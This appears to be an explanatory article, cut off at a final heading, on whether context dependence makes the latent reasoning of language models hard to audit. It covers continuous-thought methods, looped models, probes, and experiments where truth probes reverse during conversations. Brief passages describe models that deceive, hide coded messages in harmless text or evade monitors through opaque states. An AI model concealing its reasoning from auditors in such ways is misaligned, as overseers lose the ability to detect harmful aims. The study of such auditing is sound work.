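# Does sensitivity to context make the latent reasoning of AI models hard to interpret and audit?

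## Hidden states, chains of thought and reasoning without words

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and put out text. Everything in between is arithmetic on lists of numbers, which researchers call hidden states or activations. Many current models also write out their reasoning in words before they answer. People who oversee AI systems can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check how a model reached an answer and to look for signs of a harmful aim. A model can also reason in its hidden states without writing the steps down. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and anyone who wants to inspect it can examine only the numbers.

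Some tools translate a model's hidden states into words, but context may make them unreliable. Just as "bank" means different things in different sentences, a hidden state may stand for different things depending on the text before it and what the model later computes from it. If so, a tool that always translates a given state into the same words will sometimes be wrong, and an audit (an investigation of whether a model has harmful aims or hidden behaviour) that relies on the tool may be wrong too.

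### From a word to a prediction

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use to study latent reasoning, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Given the text "The capital of France is", the model looks up the last word, "is", in a table and finds its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. In the smallest GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers. Apart from some information about position, every "is" in every text starts out as the same vector.

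The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, then a small feed-forward network processes the vector at its own position. Each part adds its result to the vector. The hidden state at "is" therefore changes from layer to layer, and by the upper layers it can include information from "capital" and "France" that would be missing at an "is" in an unrelated sentence.

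Attention works through three further vectors, which each layer computes from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the layer compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every position $s$ up to and including $t$. It turns the resulting scores into weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

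Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the example, a high weight on "France" would copy much of that position's value into the state at "is".

Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same once computed, and the model stores them for reuse. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this store, the key-value cache, as the form in which a standard transformer keeps its history. The cache grows with every token. A hidden state can therefore affect the output both through the layers above it, which lead to the next word, and through its keys and values, which any later position can draw on, even many pages later.

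After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state $h_t$ by the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, here probably "Paris". It appends the token to the text and starts again with the embedding of "Paris". One run from the embedding to the scores is called a forward pass.

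### The loop through words

Within a forward pass, information can move to a later layer or a later position, but not from a late layer back to an early one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. In an ordinary transformer, the only way back to the bottom layer is through an output token, so a calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform has to pass through text.

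A chain of thought uses this loop. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. A model might first write 5 and 5, work out that the product is 25, and then write 3 and 7. Each token the model writes becomes input for later passes, so it can carry out a calculation of almost any length with a fixed number of layers.

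Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measure the longest calculation that a model can perform without a readable step in between, and call it opaque serial depth. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, it grows in proportion to

$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer, since adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. A longer chain of thought barely changes the result, because every written token counts as readable and the measurement restarts from there. Counting tokens as readable is a general assumption, and a model could in principle write words that mislead its readers.

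Reasoning through words also limits how much information a model can carry from one step to the next. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. Quanta Magazine (2025) compared the loss to the definition a photograph loses when digitized. A model may use only a small part of the hidden state's capacity for reasoning, but the gap explains why researchers have tried to let models reason without words.

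### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, did so with a method they named Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model turns $h_t$ into a token and feeds in the embedding of that token. Coconut skips the token and feeds in $h_t$ itself. If a special marker at position $i$ switches the model into this mode, its input at a later position $t$ is the sequence

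$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. The vectors $h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots$ are the continuous thoughts. Each one passes through all the layers and leaves its own keys and values, so later thoughts and the answer can draw on it as they would on a written word. A second marker ends the sequence of thoughts, and the model goes back to producing text. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the general rule as

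$$\text{next input} = g(h_t)$$

where $g$ either leaves the state as it is, as in Coconut, or is a small learned transformation.

A model needs training to use this kind of input, so Hao and colleagues introduced it in stages. For a maths problem with a written solution of three equations, the model first trains on the question, the equations and the answer. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first equation. Four thoughts then replace the first two equations, and six replace all three. For longer solutions, a last stage deletes any remaining written steps and keeps the six thoughts. At every stage, the training procedure scores the model only on the text that follows the thoughts. This objective rewards any vector that helps the model predict that text. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not require a thought to be a compressed copy of the equation it replaced.

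With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut solved 34.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths questions. The same base model solved 42.9% with a written chain of thought and 16.5% when trained to answer directly. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained Coconut only on questions, continuous thoughts and answers, its accuracy fell to 14.4%, no better than answering directly.

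Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another. In CODI a single model plays both parts. As the "teacher" it learns to produce the written solution and then the answer. As the "student" it gets only the question, generates six continuous thoughts and then answers. A small two-layer network transforms each thought before it goes back in. The training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

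$$\text{total error} = w_1 E_{\text{written}} + w_2 E_{\text{latent}} + w_3 E_{\text{match}}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each error counts. The first two errors come from ordinary text prediction, one for the teacher and one for the student. The third is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states in every layer at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". Training adjusts the student to shrink this difference. The teacher's state at that token depends on all the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state using its six vectors. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's solutions because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it.

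The GPT-2 version of CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1% with a chain of thought. A version on Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta, scored 55.6% against 61.6%.

Both methods depend on written solutions. Coconut starts from them and removes them piece by piece. CODI sets no target for individual thoughts, but it trains the student towards a state produced by reading the solution. For the maths problems, both used a set of synthetic solutions whose steps are mostly bare equations. If the vectors of such models turn out to hold recognizable arithmetic steps, this training is one obvious reason.

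### Running the same layers again

Another way to add unwritten computation, without removing any of the written words, is to use a looped transformer, which passes the hidden state through the same layers several times before producing each token. This approach, also called recurrent depth, goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Recent examples that Raschka describes include Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. Each loop uses the same weights but receives a different hidden state, so its keys and values also differ. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations store a separate set of keys and values for every layer in every loop, which multiplies the memory a model needs.

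The best-known research model of this kind is Huginn, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and three parts: a prelude $P$ of two layers, a recurrent block $R$ of four, and a coda $C$ of two. For an input text $x$ and $r$ loops it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

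The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and $p$ is the set of probabilities for the next token. The block receives $e$ on every loop, so each loop uses both the text and the previous result. With 32 loops, the eight layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn as developers train ordinary models, to predict the next token, using 800 billion tokens of text. They drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. The text was weighted towards code and mathematics and included some instruction data, so it contained human reasoning. Coconut and CODI learned their thoughts from written solutions, but nobody paired written steps with Huginn's loops, and its training objective doesn't specify what the state should hold after any given loop. Huginn is therefore a harder and perhaps fairer test of whether familiar steps can be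 found inside a model.

Huginn can still write a chain of thought. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, it solved 34.8% of the problems with 32 loops and none with one, under the stricter scoring method.

### Three kinds of unwritten reasoning

People use "latent reasoning" for different situations. Hao and colleagues note that, until recently, most researchers meant the hidden computation inside any transformer. For example, a model asked where a novel's author was born may identify the author in its middle layers and print only the town. This hidden computation happens in every model, including those that write long chains of thought, but the number of layers limits it. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculate that a run of written reasoning, however long, has the unreadable depth of one forward pass.

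Looped models that write a chain of thought raise this limit but don't remove it. Their depth between one word and the next is the depth of the loop times the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, point out that a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. Whether a model loops is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. This also applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which unconfirmed press reports describe as looped.

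Coconut and CODI differ from both because they write nothing between the question and the answer, so the depth of their unwritten computation grows with the number of continuous thoughts. In existing models this depth is still modest. Six thoughts and a final pass through the 12 layers of GPT-2 come to 84 layers of computation, fewer than Huginn performs for a single word at 32 loops. A large model that ran through thousands of continuous thoughts would reach a far greater depth.

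Some designs fall between these groups. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, writes a token at each step but also passes its last hidden state, mixed with the token's embedding, to the next step. A reader can see the chain of thought but not the computation that runs alongside it through the hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues count such a model as deep because it has a long path through unreadable states, even if it also writes words.

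Hidden reasoning of this kind is informally called "neuralese", a term whose meaning has shifted. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017) it referred to the message vectors that trained AI agents pass to one another. In current debates it usually refers to a single model's reasoning. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a scenario in which AI models gain "neuralese recurrence and memory". The scenario compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines the word more narrowly, as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence". By that definition, the hidden computation inside an ordinary forward pass is not neuralese, and a model that loops twice before each written word hardly qualifies, but one that produces thousands of continuous thoughts in a row would.

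## How the text before and after a hidden state fixes its meaning

The text before a hidden state determines the numbers it contains. Later text can't change those numbers, but it influences what the model does with them.

### Preceding and following context

In a left-to-right model, such as GPT-2 or almost any current chatbot, the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ is a function of the text up to that point:

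$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Under Aswal and colleagues' definition, a continuous thought depends only on the prompt and the thoughts before it, so the prompt ultimately determines the whole chain of thoughts.

The following context is the text and computation that come after the state. If a user adds a question $q$ after position $t$, the answer depends on the state $h_t$, on the states $S$ that the model has stored for earlier positions, and on the question:

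$$P(\text{answer}) = G(h_t, S, q)$$

A different question doesn't change $h_t$, but the model may use another part of it, or none of it. GPT-2 has exactly the same hidden state at "bank" in "The bank of the river flooded" and "The bank raised its rates", because the words that settle the meaning come later. The state may contain a guess about what comes next, but that guess can only be based on "The bank".

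Some models, most famously BERT (2018), attend to the text both before and after each token. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore treats the state of a single token in BERT as a function of the entire sequence. In such a model, the state at "bank" can reflect "river" even if "river" comes later.

A question placed before a passage is part of the context for every state in the passage and can change them all, while a question placed after the passage can change none of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a state into words according to its average effect on later output. When the opening question asked what part of speech the next word would be, words like "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. They didn't appear anywhere when the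 question asked for the next word itself, even though the model answered with an adjective.

### A state that carries "12"

Suppose a model reads "Mara has 3 boxes with 4 eggs in each." By the full stop, it has computed the total without writing it down, and the hidden state there carries the number 12.

Changing the earlier text can change what the number twelve counts. If the boxes hold pencils, there are twelve pencils. If Mara has three shelves that are each four metres long, there are twelve metres of shelf. The model might record "eggs" or "pencils" at the full stop along with the number. The vectors would then differ, and a good enough tool could tell them apart. But the model might also leave that information at the word "eggs", where attention can fetch it later. The state at the full stop could then be almost the same in all three stories, and nobody could tell from that state alone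 what there are twelve of.

If the story about eggs stays the same and only the text after it changes, the vector at the full stop is the same each time, but how precisely the model needs the number depends on what follows. If the text goes on "She uses 5. How many are left?", the model needs the exact number to get 7. If the question is "Are there more than ten?", 11 or 15 would work as well as 12. If it is "What is in the boxes?", the model doesn't need the number at all.

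Finally, a researcher can paste the vector into another problem. "Tom has 2 bags with 10 marbles in each. He loses 5. How many are left?" has the answer 15. If the state at the first full stop is replaced with the one from Mara's story, the model might use the 12 as the number of marbles and answer 7. Or it might work out 20 again from the words "2 bags" and "10 marbles", which are still in the text. The result depends on the new context as well as the vector, and researchers who swap vectors between problems have to allow for this.

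The example is invented, but *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports something similar in a real model. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,000 prompts that each described eight fictional characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states, on the states at the full stops. From a full stop in one character's description, the probe could recover that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy.

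The model encoded a character's bravery differently depending on whether the preceding text had moved on to someone else. The directions the probe used for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. A tool that had learned only one of these directions would miss bravery whenever the model encoded it in the other.

The text after a hidden state also mattered. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions about how neighbouring characters relate, such as who came after Alice or whether two characters had opposite traits. It did not use this information for questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe could read the answer there. For those, it used the states in the tall character's own description. Such limits may not hold for every model. Bogdan and Lindsey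 found that most models failed on sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which put two relations on one token, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them.

### Carried content and use

The meaning of a hidden state can refer to its carried content, which is the information someone could recover from it, or to its use, which is what the model does with the state.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representations in brains and machines. On the loosest view, a state represents anything it correlates with. Baker and colleagues also consider whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For example, a rat in a maze may register the texture of the walls in fine detail. This information doesn't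 help it find food, but becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

Format matters because a state can carry information that the model has not yet worked out. A state that holds only "3 boxes" and "4 eggs" fixes the total, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the multiplication itself and output 12. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before the identity is easy to read off. This is one reason researchers prefer simple probes, which can do little computation of their own.

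Carried content also gives no basis for calling a state mistaken. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, even though its signals carry as much information about the scene as before. An auditor who wants to know what a model misrepresents therefore needs more than a correlation.

Use is a matter of cause and effect. In the notation above, a researcher replaces $h_t$ with another vector $h'$ and compares

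$$G(h_t, S, q) \quad \text{with} \quad G(h', S, q)$$

If the answer changes, the difference between the two vectors matters for that question in that context. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says that information concerns what leads to a state, while use concerns what the state leads to. According to Chalmers, neither seems to settle meaning alone, and theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and use leaves many cases open. For instance, asking whether there are more than ten eggs can't distinguish a state that means 12 from one that means 15, because the answer is yes for both.

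How a model uses a hidden state also varies from task to task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's hidden states, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Under Harding's widely cited criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state could in principle be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria tie each finding to a particular task, which makes the finding less general. If so, evidence of what a state does in an auditor's test may not apply to other situations.

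A message can contain information that its recipient doesn't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of artificial agents on simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The messages predicted what the sender would do next, which suggested communication, but changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% to more than 99% of test games, depending on the size of the game. Messages still predicted the sender's actions when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. This correlation arose because each agent produced its messages and actions with largely the same network, and it nearly disappeared when separate networks produced them.

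The opposite mistake is to overlook a message that the receiver uses. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which one agent always truthfully announces its next move and the other picks the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change at random every round. Over many rounds, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so a measure that pools all the rounds shows no influence, even though the second agent relies on the announcement. Lowe and colleagues avoid this by varying the message within each round before averaging across rounds.

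Sensitivity to context can also cause problems for tools that read hidden states. The Jacobian lens averages a state's effects over a thousand prompts to separate what the state generally makes a model more likely to say from what the model does with it in one context. An effect that goes one way in half of the contexts and the opposite way in the other half cancels out in this average.

### Meaning as the belief a message produces

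On a third account of meaning, two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the world. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed this in *Translating Neuralese*. They wanted to translate into English the vectors that trained agents send each other, and they had no examples of matching vectors and sentences to learn from.

One of their games involves two cars that have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. Let $x_a$ be the situation of the car that sends a message $z$, and $x_b$ the situation of the car that receives it. The receiver's belief is a probability for each situation the sender might be in:

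$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

The method calculates this belief with Bayes' rule, from how often an agent would send $z$ in each possible situation. It does the same for English phrases, using a model fitted to transcripts of people playing the same game. It then scores each phrase $z'$ as a translation of $z$:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\, D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big) \,\big]$$

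$D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they match. The average covers the situations in which players are likely to use the two messages. The translation of $z$ is the phrase with the lowest score.

Matching beliefs can give a different translation from matching use. *Translating Neuralese* gives an example in which one language has a word for each of three shapes and the other only has words for "few sides" and "many sides". A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape the speaker has in mind. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. Andreas, Dragan and Klein chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that, in an idealized version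 of the game, this choice reduces the listener's expected reward only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translation's score is at most $D$, the expected reward falls by no more than $\sqrt{2D}$.

The method worked better than the alternatives in games about colours and birds, but the driving game was hard. In that game, a simulated human listener given messages translated into English identified the sender's situation 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. Agents that shared a language were right 85% of the time, and the simulated listener was right 77% of the time with messages that people had written.

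The approach uses the receiver's context to calculate beliefs, but it still outputs a dictionary with one entry per message. A vector that leads to different beliefs in different contexts gets the phrase that fits best on average.

A more serious limit for audits is that the two players share a reward, so neither gains from misleading the other. The method translates a message into the situation that prompted it. *Reflections on Neuralese* gives the example of a model that is asked for secure code and might plan either to write it faithfully or to deceive the user. Both plans arise from the same request, so a translator of this kind would turn both into "Please write me secure code". Researchers could add the sender's intentions to the list of situations, but they would then need examples in which they already knew the intention, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

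### Related problems

Several other problems also make hidden states hard to read, and solving them would not remove context dependence.

In superposition, a model packs many features into the same vector as overlapping directions. The state at the end of Mara's sentence might hold "12", "eggs" and "end of sentence" together. A tool that separated them perfectly would solve superposition, but interpreting the direction for "12" would still require the context if it stood for a total in one context and a price in another.

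Written reasoning is unfaithful when it doesn't match what the model computes. *What is neuralese?* notes that models can leave important information out of their visible reasoning. The hidden states may still be accurate. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which probes could read the correct facts from a model's hidden states even when its final output was biased or otherwise unfaithful. Context dependence concerns the next step, when an auditor translates the hidden state.

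Context dependence can mislead an auditor even when a model is hiding nothing. In this it differs from deliberate concealment, such as when a model writes harmless-looking text that contains a coded message. The two could combine, since states that look harmless without their context might help a deceptive model avoid detection.

### The argument that latent reasoning is hard to audit

The worry about context can be set out as an argument in six steps:

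1. What a hidden state means varies with the text before it and with the use that later computation makes of it.
2. A tool with a fixed vocabulary gives a vector the same reading wherever it occurs.
3. Some of its readings are therefore wrong or incomplete.
4. Tools that describe hidden states in free text do not solve the problem, because they too can miss the context or produce fluent descriptions that are false.
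5. Errors grow along a chain of hidden reasoning steps.
6. Audits that rely on these readings are therefore unreliable.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, come closest to the first three steps of the argument. They studied a fairly small set of conversations and warn that it "may be misleading to use static interpretations of features or directions". The argument's conclusion resembles the claim in *What is neuralese?* that without readable reasoning we could judge a model's safety only from its behaviour.

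The third step does not follow as directly as it seems. If a different preceding context produces a different vector, a fixed tool can give each vector its own correct reading. The tool can fail when the relevant information is stored at another position, as "eggs" might be, or when it treats two vectors as alike despite a difference that matters. Such differences can be small. In *Neural Babel*, a later attempt to translate messages between neural networks, messages about the same rule had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, and messages about different rules had 0.87. The difference became clearer only after the average message was subtracted from each one, which changed the figures to 0.25 and −0.07. Context that comes after the vector is harder for a fixed tool to handle, because the vector is the same whatever question follows.

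A reading can also be correct but incomplete, and sometimes the missing part is crucial. "12" is correct for both the eggs and the pencils, and may be all that an auditor needs. But in Chalmers's example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a list of concepts doesn't show which. Even a complete sentence wouldn't show whether it describes a goal or a belief about the world.

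For the fifth step, suppose that a tool reads each hidden step correctly 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. It would read every step correctly in 74% of chains with six thoughts, but in fewer than 1% of chains with a hundred. This matters if the auditor has to reconstruct the whole chain. If a harmful plan would show up in many steps and the auditor only needs to recognize one of them, a longer chain gives the auditor more chances. The model's own computation can also go wrong. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) warns that when latent thoughts lose part of a question, this can affect later reasoning. But the model still has the original question, so its answer may look plausible and the loss may go unnoticed.

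### Words also depend on context

Ordinary words depend on context too. "Twelve" can mean twelve of anything, and "bank" has several meanings, but people who have read the rest of the sentence rarely get confused. A hidden state may be no harder to understand than a word if an auditor has its context.

An auditor has some advantages over an ordinary reader. A model's developer can record everything the model processed, rerun it from any point, change one vector and try different questions. The functions $F$ and $G$ are fully available, whereas nobody can rerun a speaker's brain. Context dependence therefore doesn't make hidden states unreadable in principle, but it does mean that a translator should take the context as an input along with the vector.

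But the comparison has limits. Readers know the senses of "bank" because they have seen the word in many sentences by people who use it as they do. Readers have no such shared experience with hidden states, and *Translating Neuralese* points out that there are no bilingual speakers to learn from. Some states may also have no short equivalent in words. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that the space of possible vectors is so much larger than the vocabulary that a concept useful to a model could be very hard to express.

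The context may also be unreadable. A reader can interpret "bank" from the ordinary words around it, but the immediate context of the fifth continuous thought is the four continuous thoughts before it. An auditor still has the original question, which determines the whole chain, but may not be able to follow how the model got from one thought to the next. A real-time monitor also has to judge a state before the model has used it.

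Giving a translator the context also has a drawback. The translator could infer from Mara's story that there are twelve eggs and report this, whatever the hidden state contains. Its descriptions would sound more accurate, but an auditor would find it harder to tell whether they came from the state or the text.

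## Measured changes in what hidden states represent during a conversation

The argument's first step is that the meaning of a hidden state varies with its context. This claim applies to ordinary chat models as well as to models that reason in vectors. Researchers can test it by fitting a probe in one context and applying it unchanged in another. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a probe that separates true answers from false ones. Auditors would like to use such probes to detect when a model is lying.

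### A probe for factual answers

The main experiments use the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Because "yes" and "no" are right equally often, a probe can't succeed just by telling the two words apart. The researchers ran Gemma on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

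The probe is a logistic regression. It gives each hidden state $h$ a score

$$\phi = w \cdot h + b$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights pick out a direction in the space of hidden states, and a higher score means that the probe rates the answer as more factual. To summarize a set of questions $q_i$, each with a true answer $a_i^+$ and a false answer $a_i^-$, Lampinen and colleagues add up the differences:

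$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

The margin is positive when the probe rates the true answers higher overall, negative when it rates the false answers higher, and zero when it rates them equally.

The researchers trained the first version of the probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. It separated true from false answers cleanly until they added a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The announcement alone weakened the separation. After two examples, including one in which the model states that the Earth is larger than the sun, the margin between true and false answers turned negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

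The probe may have learned to identify the answer expected in context, which is usually the true answer but not on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, using the real facts as labels in both cases. To do well, this probe had to find a direction that marks the true answer whether or not the user has asked for falsehoods. They used the stricter probe for the conversations that follow.

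### Consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. The other is a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. At several points, they tested the probe on generic questions and on questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

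In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions but became negative for questions on the topic. This reversal appeared across the layers where the probe could detect factuality, from about layer 24 upwards.

Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
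|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The line between generic and topical questions isn't sharp. Questions about identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", counted as generic, but a conversation in which the model becomes a god made it worse at answering them. It is also debatable which answers about consciousness are correct, and the researchers treat a denial of qualia as the factual answer. They included the chakras conversation partly because the correct answers to its questions are less ambiguous.

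The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker version of the effect, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it uses context less in general. Contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a truth direction without labelled answers, did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified generic questions well without earlier text. After a long conversation, many of the directions from these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

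### Live conversations, stories and corrections

Replaying a script might affect a model differently from a real exchange. To check, Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, changing the user's messages only where the replies required it. The margin reversed similarly.

Science fiction changed the readings far less than the conversation about consciousness did. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the readings, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. The topic alone therefore doesn't explain the reversals.

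In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier answers. This moved the margin a long way back towards the correct answers, but not above zero.

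These experiments cover few conversations, and they measure the hidden state after the answer has been given, so they can't show whether the model used that state to choose the answer. Lampinen and colleagues examined whether the model uses its hidden state this way in a separate steering experiment. They found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted "yes", and added it to the hidden state. With no earlier text, this pushed the model towards "yes" on every topic. After the full chakras conversation, the same change made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. They tested only an empty context and the end of each conversation, so the experiment doesn't show when the effect reversed.

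### How a prompt rearranges concepts

A change in how concepts relate to one another could explain why the same push has different effects. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) produced such a change in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. To continue the list correctly, the model had to work out which words were neighbours on the grid, which had nothing to do with their ordinary meanings.

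Park and colleagues averaged the recent hidden states for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot came to resemble the grid. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

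They measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the new arrangement helps the model predict the next word. Giving every word the same state would also lower the energy, but the words' states stayed distinct in the plots.

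A word's usual meaning can remain in a model's hidden states after context gives it a new one. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order, the usual order from Monday to Sunday remained in the two most prominent directions, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. A tool that read only the most prominent directions would have shown the usual order instead.

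A single instruction can also change how a model relates concepts to each other. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For each persona, they placed 9,493 common words on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from good to bad. Without a persona, the two scales were unrelated (correlation 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" for the liberal persona (0.75), as did words closer to "conservative" for the conservative persona (0.79).

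These shifts also changed the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed hidden states along one scale, such as soft to hard, and measured how the model's ratings changed on another, such as good to bad. The scales lined up differently in the two personas, and these differences predicted differences in the side effects, with a correlation of 0.69 across 1,056 pairs of scales.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

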